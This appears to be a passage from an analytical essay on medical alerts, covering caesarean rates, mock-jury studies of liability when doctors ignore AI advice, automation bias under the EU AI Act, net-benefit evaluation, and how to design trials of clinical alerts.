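*These hospitals figured out how to slash C-section rates* (Kliff and Pallaro, 2025) reports that the caesarean rate among healthy first-time mothers at Rochester General Hospital in New York fell from 40% in 2019 to 25% in 2025. The national rate for first-time mothers rose slightly over the same period. The hospital had already stopped paying doctors more for caesareans than for vaginal births. It then sent low-risk women to midwives, introduced a checklist of steps to try before operating, and confronted doctors with their individual caesarean rates.

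Franciscan Health Olympia Fields in Illinois cut its rate by a third over a similar period, to 20%. It showed doctors how they compared with their colleagues, and put signs on the doors of first-time mothers to remind staff that these women usually need more time.

Kliff and Pallaro attribute neither change to malpractice reform. The hospitals greatly reduced operations while the threat of lawsuits remained, so that threat can't have made the earlier operations unavoidable. Doctors apparently had room to operate less and either hadn't used it or hadn't known about it. But Rochester's drop was among the steepest at 1,600 hospitals, and when a hospital is picked for an extreme result, part of that result is often due to chance or to a change in its patients. The hospital also made several changes close together, so nobody can say which one worked. The article doesn't report how the babies fared,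 which would be a central question in a lawsuit.

Pay gives doctors and hospitals another reason to operate. Insurers pay American hospitals an average of about $17,000 for a caesarean and just over $11,000 for a vaginal birth, and Kliff and Pallaro cite studies in which caesareans became less common after insurers made the payments equal. A Rochester obstetrician recalled that under the old system he could spend hours with a woman and then lose the fee to a colleague if she delivered after his shift ended. He could avoid losing it by operating before he left.

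Time of day seems to matter too. In a study of more than 115,000 women in labour at 25 hospitals, caesareans clustered in the early evening, which suggests that doctors wanted to avoid operating late at night. The pattern could also arise because hospitals start many inductions at set times, and those labours may stall at similar hours. Pay and the wish to avoid operating late are both motives unrelated to fear of liability.

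*Lessons from a multidisciplinary partnership involving women parliamentarians* reports that caesarean rates in Italy range from 23% in one region to 62% in another. It lists fear of lawsuits among the causes, alongside hospital payments, the organisation of services and limited access to pain relief. National malpractice law can't by itself explain the gap, because it applies in every region, but people in some regions may sue more often.

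Liability therefore explains why staff keep the monitor on better than it explains how often they perform caesareans. Staff in several countries say they want the monitor's record, and American courts give them a reason to follow local custom. The caesarean rate seems to depend more on pay, feedback and local habits. These causes also reinforce one another, since a habit that spreads because it is convenient can become the standard that courts enforce.

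### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

AI systems could create the same pressure in other fields, because they leave a record of what they flagged and when. Few courts have ruled on such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

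When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment. Participants apparently gave doctors some credit for following the AI as well as for following custom, whereas lawyers had expected jurors to punish doctors who departed from normal practice on an AI's advice. These results give overseers who fear liability a reason to agree with the system, at least when its advice is conventional.

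Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to an ignored alert in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient by answering no.

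| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had flagged the problem, the share of people who blamed the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed the problem, its miss gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame. If a verdict costs the same in each case, the flag raises the expected penalty for a miss by about 20 to 30%, and a hospital that installs the software raises L for its own radiologists.

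Telling participants how often the AI was wrong clearly reduced the blame for the brain bleed, but chance could explain the difference for the cancer. This could matter a lot in practice, because many real alerts are false far more than half the time. In the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model, about seven in eight patients with an alert didn't have sepsis. A doctor who can show a court that figure may find it easier to defend a reasonable decision to wait, so publishing an alert's positive predictive value could bring her private threshold closer to the patient's.

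Participants in the experiments read a short description on a screen and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle without a trial, although both sides base settlements partly on what they expect a jury would do. The radiologist experiment covered only misses. It didn't test how people would judge a radiologist who obeyed a false flag and sent a healthy patient for a biopsy, so it measured L but not M.

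More blame may not make overseers more careful. In laboratory studies, accountability reduced automation bias when people had to answer for the overall accuracy of their decisions. But a lawsuit over an ignored alert holds a doctor accountable for only one kind of error, which she could avoid by obeying every alert without checking whether it was right.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in medical devices, and others that affect people's rights in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

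In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Under the original Act, its duties were to apply from August 2026 to systems in the listed areas of use, and from August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Article 14 has therefore not yet changed what most overseers must do, and nobody can measure its effects yet.

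Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act gives the developer the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, when the organisation using the system should have that duty instead, or at least share it. The Act does require that organisation to appoint competent overseers. The developer controls the system's design, but automation bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and workplace, which are outside the developer's control. Even if a developer supplied a clear warning, a hospital could give the radiologist too many scans to heed it.

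Awareness of automation bias may also help less than lawmakers assumed. When Skitka taught students about the bias, they followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid but missed just as many events that it did not flag. If overseers respond the same way, Article 14 will help more with false alerts than with missing ones.

Overseers may also overcorrect. The Act warns them about trusting a system too much but not about trusting it too little, so an overseer who rejects good advice may feel that she is complying with the law. The experiments on uncertainty flags show how this could happen, since hedges placed at random made people reject some correct answers as well as wrong ones. The harm depends on how often the system is right. If an AI system is right in 95 of 100 cases and a warning makes overseers reject a tenth of its outputs regardless of quality, they will reject 19 correct outputs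 for every wrong one.

A radiologist in Europe might then face opposing pressures when an AI system flags a scan. Her training on the system teaches her not to trust it automatically, but the mock-jury results suggest that people will blame her more if she dismisses the flag and is wrong. The training helps the patient if the flag is false, and the fear of liability helps if it is correct, but she can't tell in advance which it is.

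Enforcing Article 14 will be difficult for a similar reason. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would often need to know what the right decision was, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is hard or impossible for many decisions. Even when a person and an AI make the same mistake, that doesn't prove automation bias, because a radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI reading may have deferred to it or may have found the image just as misleading. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that the requirements for compliance can change with the evidence.

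## How the value of an alert should be judged

When a hospital switches on an alert, staff make extra checks, treat some patients sooner and others needlessly, and may pay less attention to patients who don't trigger it. Judging the alert therefore means judging the policy of using it with that hospital's staff and workload. The value of that policy is the difference between what happens to everyone under it and what would have happened to them without it.

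Judging an alert by only one part of the process can give the wrong answer. INFANT's software matched expert obstetricians on old recordings, yet babies did no better when staff could see its alerts. The warfarin alert was very effective at stopping prescriptions, but it also stopped some that patients needed. Human oversight can also add errors, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so a fair assessment has to count the harm overseers cause as well as the harm they prevent.

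### How the usual measures mislead

Accuracy, the share of all cases that an alert classifies correctly, is a poor measure of an alert's value when problems are rare. If a problem affects one person in 100, an alarm that never sounds classifies 99% of people correctly while missing every problem.

Researchers more often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random person with the problem than to a random person without it. The AUC depends only on how the software ranks people, so it can be high even when the predicted risks are dangerously wrong. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every man's predicted risk of serious prostate cancer by ten. The AUC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and might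 well refuse a biopsy.

Positive predictive value is more useful to the person answering the alert, but a low value can be acceptable if the response does little harm. An alert with a high value can still be worthless, because a designer can raise the value by making the alert sound only in obvious cases, when staff already know about the problem.

Override rates don't distinguish good dismissals from bad ones, as Nanji's comparison of allergy and kidney-dose alerts showed. Response speed has a similar flaw, because a fast response to a false alert only makes a needless action happen sooner. Staff can also meet a speed target by clicking a button. In the SCREEN trial, nurses acknowledged most of the visible sepsis alerts, but few of the patients had an early lactate test.

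Final outcomes, such as death or disability, matter most, but they are often too rare to measure well. A disappointing result also doesn't show whether the signal, the response or the treatment failed. *Reducing stillbirths*, a review of screening and monitoring in pregnancy and labour, found that most studies didn't report what effect treatment had after a positive test. Brocklehurst planned to measure staff behaviour in INFANT for this reason. Outcomes should determine whether an alert is worth having, and other measures, such as staff behaviour, can help explain why.

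### Net benefit

Large trials are slow, so it helps to estimate an alert's value from its hits and false alarms first. Net benefit does this by putting both on one scale:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people watched and t is the action threshold. The fraction t ÷ (1 − t) equals H ÷ B, the harm of a needless action divided by the benefit of a needed one. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) compare this fraction to the exchange rate an importer needs to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

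In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a real problem, and a hospital can choose between two alerts. Alert A catches 40 of the 100 and sounds for 1% of healthy patients. Alert B catches 90 and sounds for 10% of healthy patients. The last two rows of the table give net benefit per 10,000 patients.

| | Alert A | Alert B | Never act | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems caught | 40 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
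| Needless actions | 99 | 990 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 28.8% | 8.3% | none | 1.0% |
| Net benefit if B is 50 times H (t = 2.0%) | 38 | 70 | 0 | −98 |
| Net benefit if B is 9 times H (t = 10%) | 29 | −20 | 0 | −1,000 |

Alert A is more accurate than Alert B, and its alerts are right more than three times as often. But if a needed action does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm, Alert B is much more useful. Its net benefit is 70, equivalent to catching 70 problems with no needless actions. Alert A becomes more useful when the ratio falls below about 18, and at 9 Alert B is worse than having no alert.

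The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, is also higher for Alert A (0.33 against 0.15), whatever the harms and benefits. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes F1 as unsuitable for clinical decisions because it ignores true negatives. The paper recommends reporting the AUC with a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

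An alert also has to do better than acting on everyone or on no one. In an example from Vickers and colleagues' 2016 article, 25 of 100 men with a suspicious blood test have a serious prostate cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. If a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, the net benefit per 100 men is 16.7 for biopsying every man and 16.4 for biopsying only those with a positive marker, so using the marker is slightly worse. If the doctor would do at most five, the figures are 6.3 and 9.5, and the marker helps.

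Because people disagree about the threshold, researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. An alert that has the highest net benefit across the whole range is a safe choice. If it is best over only part of the range, the decision depends on whose values apply.

#### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that someone acts on every alert and never acts without one. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always happen in practice and that studies of the actual effect may still be needed. In the example, suppose staff act on 90% of the alerts from Alert A but only 40% of those from Alert B, because so many of Alert B's are false. If they choose which alerts to act on at random, and B is 50 times H, the net benefit is 34 for Alert A and 28 for Alert B, so Alert A becomes the better one, although the formula had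 ranked it lower.

Counting every correct alert as useful credits the system with problems that staff would have found anyway. In the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model, 843 of the 6,971 patients with an alert had sepsis, and staff had treated all but 183 of them in time. If one useful alert makes up for 50 useless ones, counting all 843 as useful gives a net benefit of about 720 cases. Counting only the 183 gives about 47.

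Being tested or monitored may be a burden, even for people who never set off an alert. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one real case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30, the burden of each test is 1/30 of the value of a true positive, and they subtract that from the net benefit. For the fetal monitor, the burden is hours attached to a machine that makes it harder to move about or use a birthing pool.

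### One seizure against 15 caesareans

The standard estimate from fetal monitoring trials is that monitoring prevents one newborn seizure and leads to 15 extra caesareans for every 667 women monitored. Neither the trials nor Dakkak and colleagues, who quote the estimate, show how much lasting harm these seizures and caesareans cause. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing one seizure outweighs the harm of 15 extra caesareans. The pooled rates also imply about ten extra births with forceps or vacuum per 667 women, which the usual summary omits.

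Much of an alert's value depends on what would have happened to the baby whose seizure the monitor prevented. The table uses three assumptions about this, two of them from studies described earlier. The last column applies the 4.1% rate of major complications that Nelson and colleagues gave for caesareans during labour.

| Assumption about the seizures prevented | Would have led to lasting harm | Extra caesareans per child spared | Major complications per child spared |
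|---|---|---|---|
| As harmful as brain disturbance in the Swedish teenagers | 35 in 43 | 18 | 0.8 |
| As often followed by cerebral palsy as seizures in Dublin's listening group | 3 in 21 | 105 | 4.3 |
| Rarely harmful (an invented figure) | 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 62 |

Many parents would probably accept the exchange under the first assumption, but few would under the third. In the Dublin trial, as many children with seizures went on to have cerebral palsy with monitoring as without it. That result is less favourable than the second row, though the numbers were tiny.

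The harm from the extra caesareans is also uncertain. Most of the complications in the table are serious bleeding, from which most women recover. But a caesarean leaves a scar on the womb that can make later pregnancies more dangerous, so the harm is greater for a woman who wants several more children than for one having her last. Alfirevic and colleagues point out that the trials didn't assess the risks of these operations for mothers. The number of extra operations per seizure prevented could also range from 5 to 61, depending on the analysis and on how common caesareans already are.

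On this evidence, monitoring is worthwhile only if a substantial share of the seizures it prevents would have caused lasting damage and few of the extra caesareans do. It is plausible that many severe seizures cause such damage, but the Dublin results give some reason to doubt that the ones monitoring prevents do. If neither the seizures nor the operations did lasting harm, monitoring would spare one baby a short, frightening illness for every 15 women who had to recover from surgery, and most people would probably choose to avoid the operations.

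One could also credit the monitor with the deaths it may prevent. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the best expected result even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as someone rushing home should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35. The pooled trials found 14% fewer deaths with monitoring, or about a third of a death prevented per 667 women. Under the same rule, one must also count cerebral palsy, which was 75% more common with monitoring in the pooled trials and 20% more common in Dublin. That adds between a third of a case and 1.3 cases per 667 women. Neither estimate deserves much weight, but counting only the favourable one would be inconsistent.

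### Fetal monitoring as a screening programme

In *Electronic Fetal Monitoring as a Public Health Screening Program* (2010), David Grimes and Jeffrey Peipert judged fetal monitoring by the standards for a mass screening test, because nearly every woman in labour is monitored and nearly every baby is healthy. Skeptical OB's *Is electronic fetal monitoring a failure?* (2010) quotes their main calculation.

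One paper on fetal monitoring assumed a sensitivity of 57%, a specificity of 69% and 50 deaths during labour per 100,000 births. On those figures, 31,013 of every 100,000 labours would produce worrying tracings, and 29 of those babies would die, or about one in 1,069. The paper gave a positive predictive value of 37% for acidaemia, which affected 10% of babies in one large trial. It concluded that monitoring had failed as a screening programme because the target conditions are rare and the test is mediocre.

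Arnold and Gawrys give the same sensitivity and specificity for acidosis, so applying them to deaths is questionable, but this hardly affects the result. Even if the monitor flagged all 50 babies who would die, only about one in 620 worrying tracings would be followed by a death, because 31% of healthy babies would also have a worrying tracing.

Skeptical OB objects that the monitor is supposed to prevent deaths, not to identify babies certain to die, and that any test for a rare outcome will be wrong most of the time. Both points are correct. If a caesarean always saved the baby, one death prevented for 1,068 needless operations might still seem acceptable to some people. The "arithmetic of failure" in the article's subtitle can't establish failure unless we also know how well the response to an alert works and how much harm that response does.

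The blog's comparison with breast screening is less convincing, because there is an estimate of the benefit of screening, while the trials of fetal monitoring have produced no reliable estimate of its benefit. The blog says that only about 10% of positive mammograms indicate cancer, and that screening women under 50 saves one life per 1,400 women, yet people protested when experts recommended stopping it. The fetal monitoring trials are a much stronger reason to doubt the monitor than its positive predictive value.

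The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force had already recommended against routine monitoring for low-risk women in *Screening for Intrapartum Electronic Fetal Monitoring* (1996). It found too little evidence to recommend for or against monitoring high-risk women. MDedge's *Refining the use of electronic fetal monitoring* lists these as "D" and "C" ratings, respectively. American hospitals still continued to monitor nearly all women in labor.

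### When prevention makes a true alert look false

The blog's first objection to Grimes and Peipert applies to any alert that people act on. Suppose an alert sounds for 100 patients, 40 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records will then show 10 true alerts and 90 false ones, although 40 were correct. A hospital that looked only at the records might switch off an alert that was helping 30 of every 100 patients it flagged.

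Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a useful model's AUC can fall after a hospital starts using it, for the same reason. They suggest that this possibility changes how to interpret the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, but it can't plausibly explain most of that model's poor performance. The model missed 1,709 patients who developed sepsis. For its true sensitivity to have been 80%, 6,836 of the patients with an alert, or 98% of them, would have to have had sepsis or been about to develop it.

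They also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates. If a model predicts a 40% risk for a group, and 40% of the group have the problem both before and after doctors start using the model, then using it has made no difference to that group. Either doctors treated these patients as they always had, or the new treatment didn't work. Good calibration is therefore reassuring before staff can see the predictions, but afterwards it can be a sign that the model is useless. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone alike, so it will fit real hospitals only roughly.

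### When an alert makes its own prediction come true

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful alert can look increasingly accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, because they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

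Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When everyone had radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones were alive after six months. Under the new policy, the figures are 70 and 30. Twenty more patients have died, but the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, has risen from 0.60 to 0.70. The hospital might take the higher AUC as proof that the model works.

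In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, whether a rise or fall in AUC is good or bad depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. If nobody had the treatment before and doctors now give it to high-risk patients, a fall means the treatment is preventing the predicted harm. In the radiotherapy example, a rise means patients are losing a treatment they needed. The paper's simulations produced harmful models of this kind even with ordinary treatment effects.

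Similarly, if a program on a labour ward predicted which women would need a caesarean for fetal distress, and doctors operated because of its warnings, every such operation would count as a correct prediction.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for focusing on predictive performance when they ask developers to monitor medical AI after its release. Hospitals need to track how treatment changes and what happens to patients as well. They also need a comparison group without the alert to know what would have happened otherwise.

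### What each kind of study can answer

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, with alerts hidden from staff | Does the software flag the right people early enough? | Nobody responds, so it can't measure benefit |
| Before-and-after comparison | Did results change when the alert arrived? | Other things may have changed too |
| Trial that randomises patients | Does seeing the alert for a patient help that patient? | Staff may learn from it and treat the other group better |
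| Trial that randomises wards or hospitals | Does giving a team the alert help its patients? | It needs many sites, and they may differ |
| Staggered roll-out in random order | Does the alert help as each site adopts it? | Sites have the alert later than they go without it, so time trends can distort the result |
| Trial of withdrawal | Does an alert already in use still help? | Staff may have lost the skills it replaced |

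The natural first step is to run the alert silently, without showing it to staff. This avoids both of the traps above because nobody acts on the alert. If it performs badly, it can be dropped before it bothers anyone. Good performance in a silent run is much weaker evidence that the alert will help, as INFANT showed. Staff also prevent some of the predicted problems through ordinary care during a silent run, so the count of false alerts may still be too high.

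Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers, so that some have access to a model and others don't, and comparing the results for all their patients. INFANT randomised individual women instead because too few hospitals had the equipment, so it couldn't rule out that staff had learned from the alerts. A staggered roll-out is easier to arrange when managers have already decided that every ward will get the alert, but other events during the roll-out can obscure the alert's effect. In SCREEN, the effect of the alerts was difficult to separate from that of the pandemic.

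Trials that withdraw an alert are the best way to reassess one that spread before anyone tested it. Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020 could have been informative if the hospital had paused them on randomly chosen wards. For the fetal monitor, hospitals could be randomly assigned to go back to listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals in low-risk labors, but they would have to retrain their staff first. Otherwise the trial would measure the harm of taking the monitor away from staff who no longer know how to work without it, which may differ from the benefit of introducing it.

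#### Compared with what?

An alert's value also depends on what people do without it. The trials of the fetal monitor compared it with listening to the fetal heartbeat, which Kripke, in *Why Are We Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring?*, calls a "high-touch, low-tech" method. Listening brings a person to the bedside every few minutes, and some of the difference in caesarean rates may come from that attention.

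A hospital should compare an alert with what it would actually do without one. If a ward can't spare midwives to listen every 15 minutes, the trials are of little use in its decision. Alfirevic and colleagues leave open whether future trials should test monitoring under ideal conditions or in routine care. Results from routine care are more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy an alert, because its staff will be as busy and distracted as anyone else's. Results under ideal conditions are more useful to a designer who wants to know whether the signal could ever help.

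### Why rare harms need very large trials

A trial's precision depends mainly on how many poor outcomes occur in it, and hardly at all on how many people stay well. Brocklehurst expected poor outcomes in 3 of every 1,000 births and wanted a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5. That required 46,000 births, which would produce about 69 poor outcomes in one group and 35 in the other. If poor outcomes had been twice as common, 22,000 births would have been enough.

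Detecting a proportional reduction half as large takes roughly four times as many births, so detecting a fall of a quarter instead of a half would have taken around 200,000. An alert that prevented a quarter of serious birth injuries would be a major achievement, but a trial as large as INFANT could easily have missed that benefit if poor outcomes had been as rare as expected.

Brocklehurst and colleagues kept the INFANT trial to a manageable size by combining deaths, brain disturbance and long stays in a neonatal unit into one outcome. They expected each to make up about a third of the total. Instead, long stays occurred in 6 per 1,000 births, and deaths in only 0.3 per 1,000, compared with an expected 1.05. The total was higher than expected, which made the trial better at detecting small differences, but mostly in long stays, the mildest outcome. At the observed death rate, a trial would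 need about half a million births to detect a halving of deaths alone.

A combined outcome can also hide opposite effects, for example if alerts prevented deaths but caused more illness. Brocklehurst thought this very unlikely in INFANT, since preventing oxygen shortage should improve every part of the outcome. That is reasonable for benefits to the baby, but harms to the mother need to be counted separately.

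Over-intervention is much easier to detect than prevented deaths because it is more common. INFANT could precisely measure a small change in caesareans, but not a change in deaths. A trial may therefore establish an alert's harms long before it establishes any benefits. A lack of evidence for a benefit does not prove that there is none, but developers sometimes wrongly assume that a benefit too rare to measure must exist.

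### Whether AI changes too fast for trials

INFANT's British funder commissioned the trial in 2006, and the results appeared in 2017. An AI developer may replace its model many times in eleven years, so critics can reasonably say that a trial this long would test software nobody uses any more.

People change more slowly than software, which is partly why an older trial can still be relevant. INFANT's panel thought that most of the preventable harm came from what staff did after they had recognised a problem. If that is right, the trial's finding still matters for a newer program that sends better warnings to the same ward. It doesn't settle whether that program helps, especially if the program produces far fewer alerts or uses different information.

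Researchers can also test the service instead of one version of the software. They would randomise wards to have the alert or not, and let the developer update it during the trial within limits agreed in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already has principles for approving some planned updates to medical AI together with the original product. The trial would estimate the effect of a regularly updated alert, which is what hospitals buy. It couldn't show which version caused the effect, so each large update should run silently first to check whether it changes how many alerts staff would receive and for which patients.

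Much of the delay comes from recruiting too few people at a time. INFANT took more than three and a half years to enrol about 46,000 women at 24 maternity units. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so it reaches that number roughly every five days. A record system used in hundreds of hospitals could randomise which wards see a new alert and collect common outcomes automatically within months. Trials of warnings from software agents could be faster still, since a developer could vary the warnings at random across a huge number of sessions. Serious harms would still be rare, and some take years to appear, but needless interruptions and ordinary mistakes would be common enough to measure quickly.

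Another option is to keep a small, randomly chosen group without the alert after everyone else has it. This would show whether the alert still helped as the software and staff changed, and would avoid both problems with the records. It is fair to that group only while the benefit is in real doubt. When no randomised trial is feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies as the next best choice.

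None of these methods is quick enough for an alert that a developer is about to release, and a technology can spread while people wait for evidence. Nearly all American obstetric training programmes were already using the fetal monitor when its first randomised trials appeared in 1976. If an alert can't be tested before its release, hospitals can at least adopt it in a random order.

#### Reporting standards

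*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current general standard for reporting randomised trials. Trials of AI also have the 2020 CONSORT-AI checklist. It adds 11 items to the 2010 version of the general standard, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a 2026 review, still uses the AI checklist but breaks its items into specific questions, including who is meant to use the system, where it fits into a patient's care, and what quality of input data it needs. The last question would have been useful for INFANT, where the monitor sometimes sent the software the mother's pulse instead of the baby's.

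To judge an alert, readers also need to know how many alerts each staff member received per shift, what share they acted on, what they did, and how often staff in the comparison group did the same without being alerted. A hospital could then judge whether the result is likely to hold on its own wards, where staff may be busier and the condition the alert warns of may be rarer.
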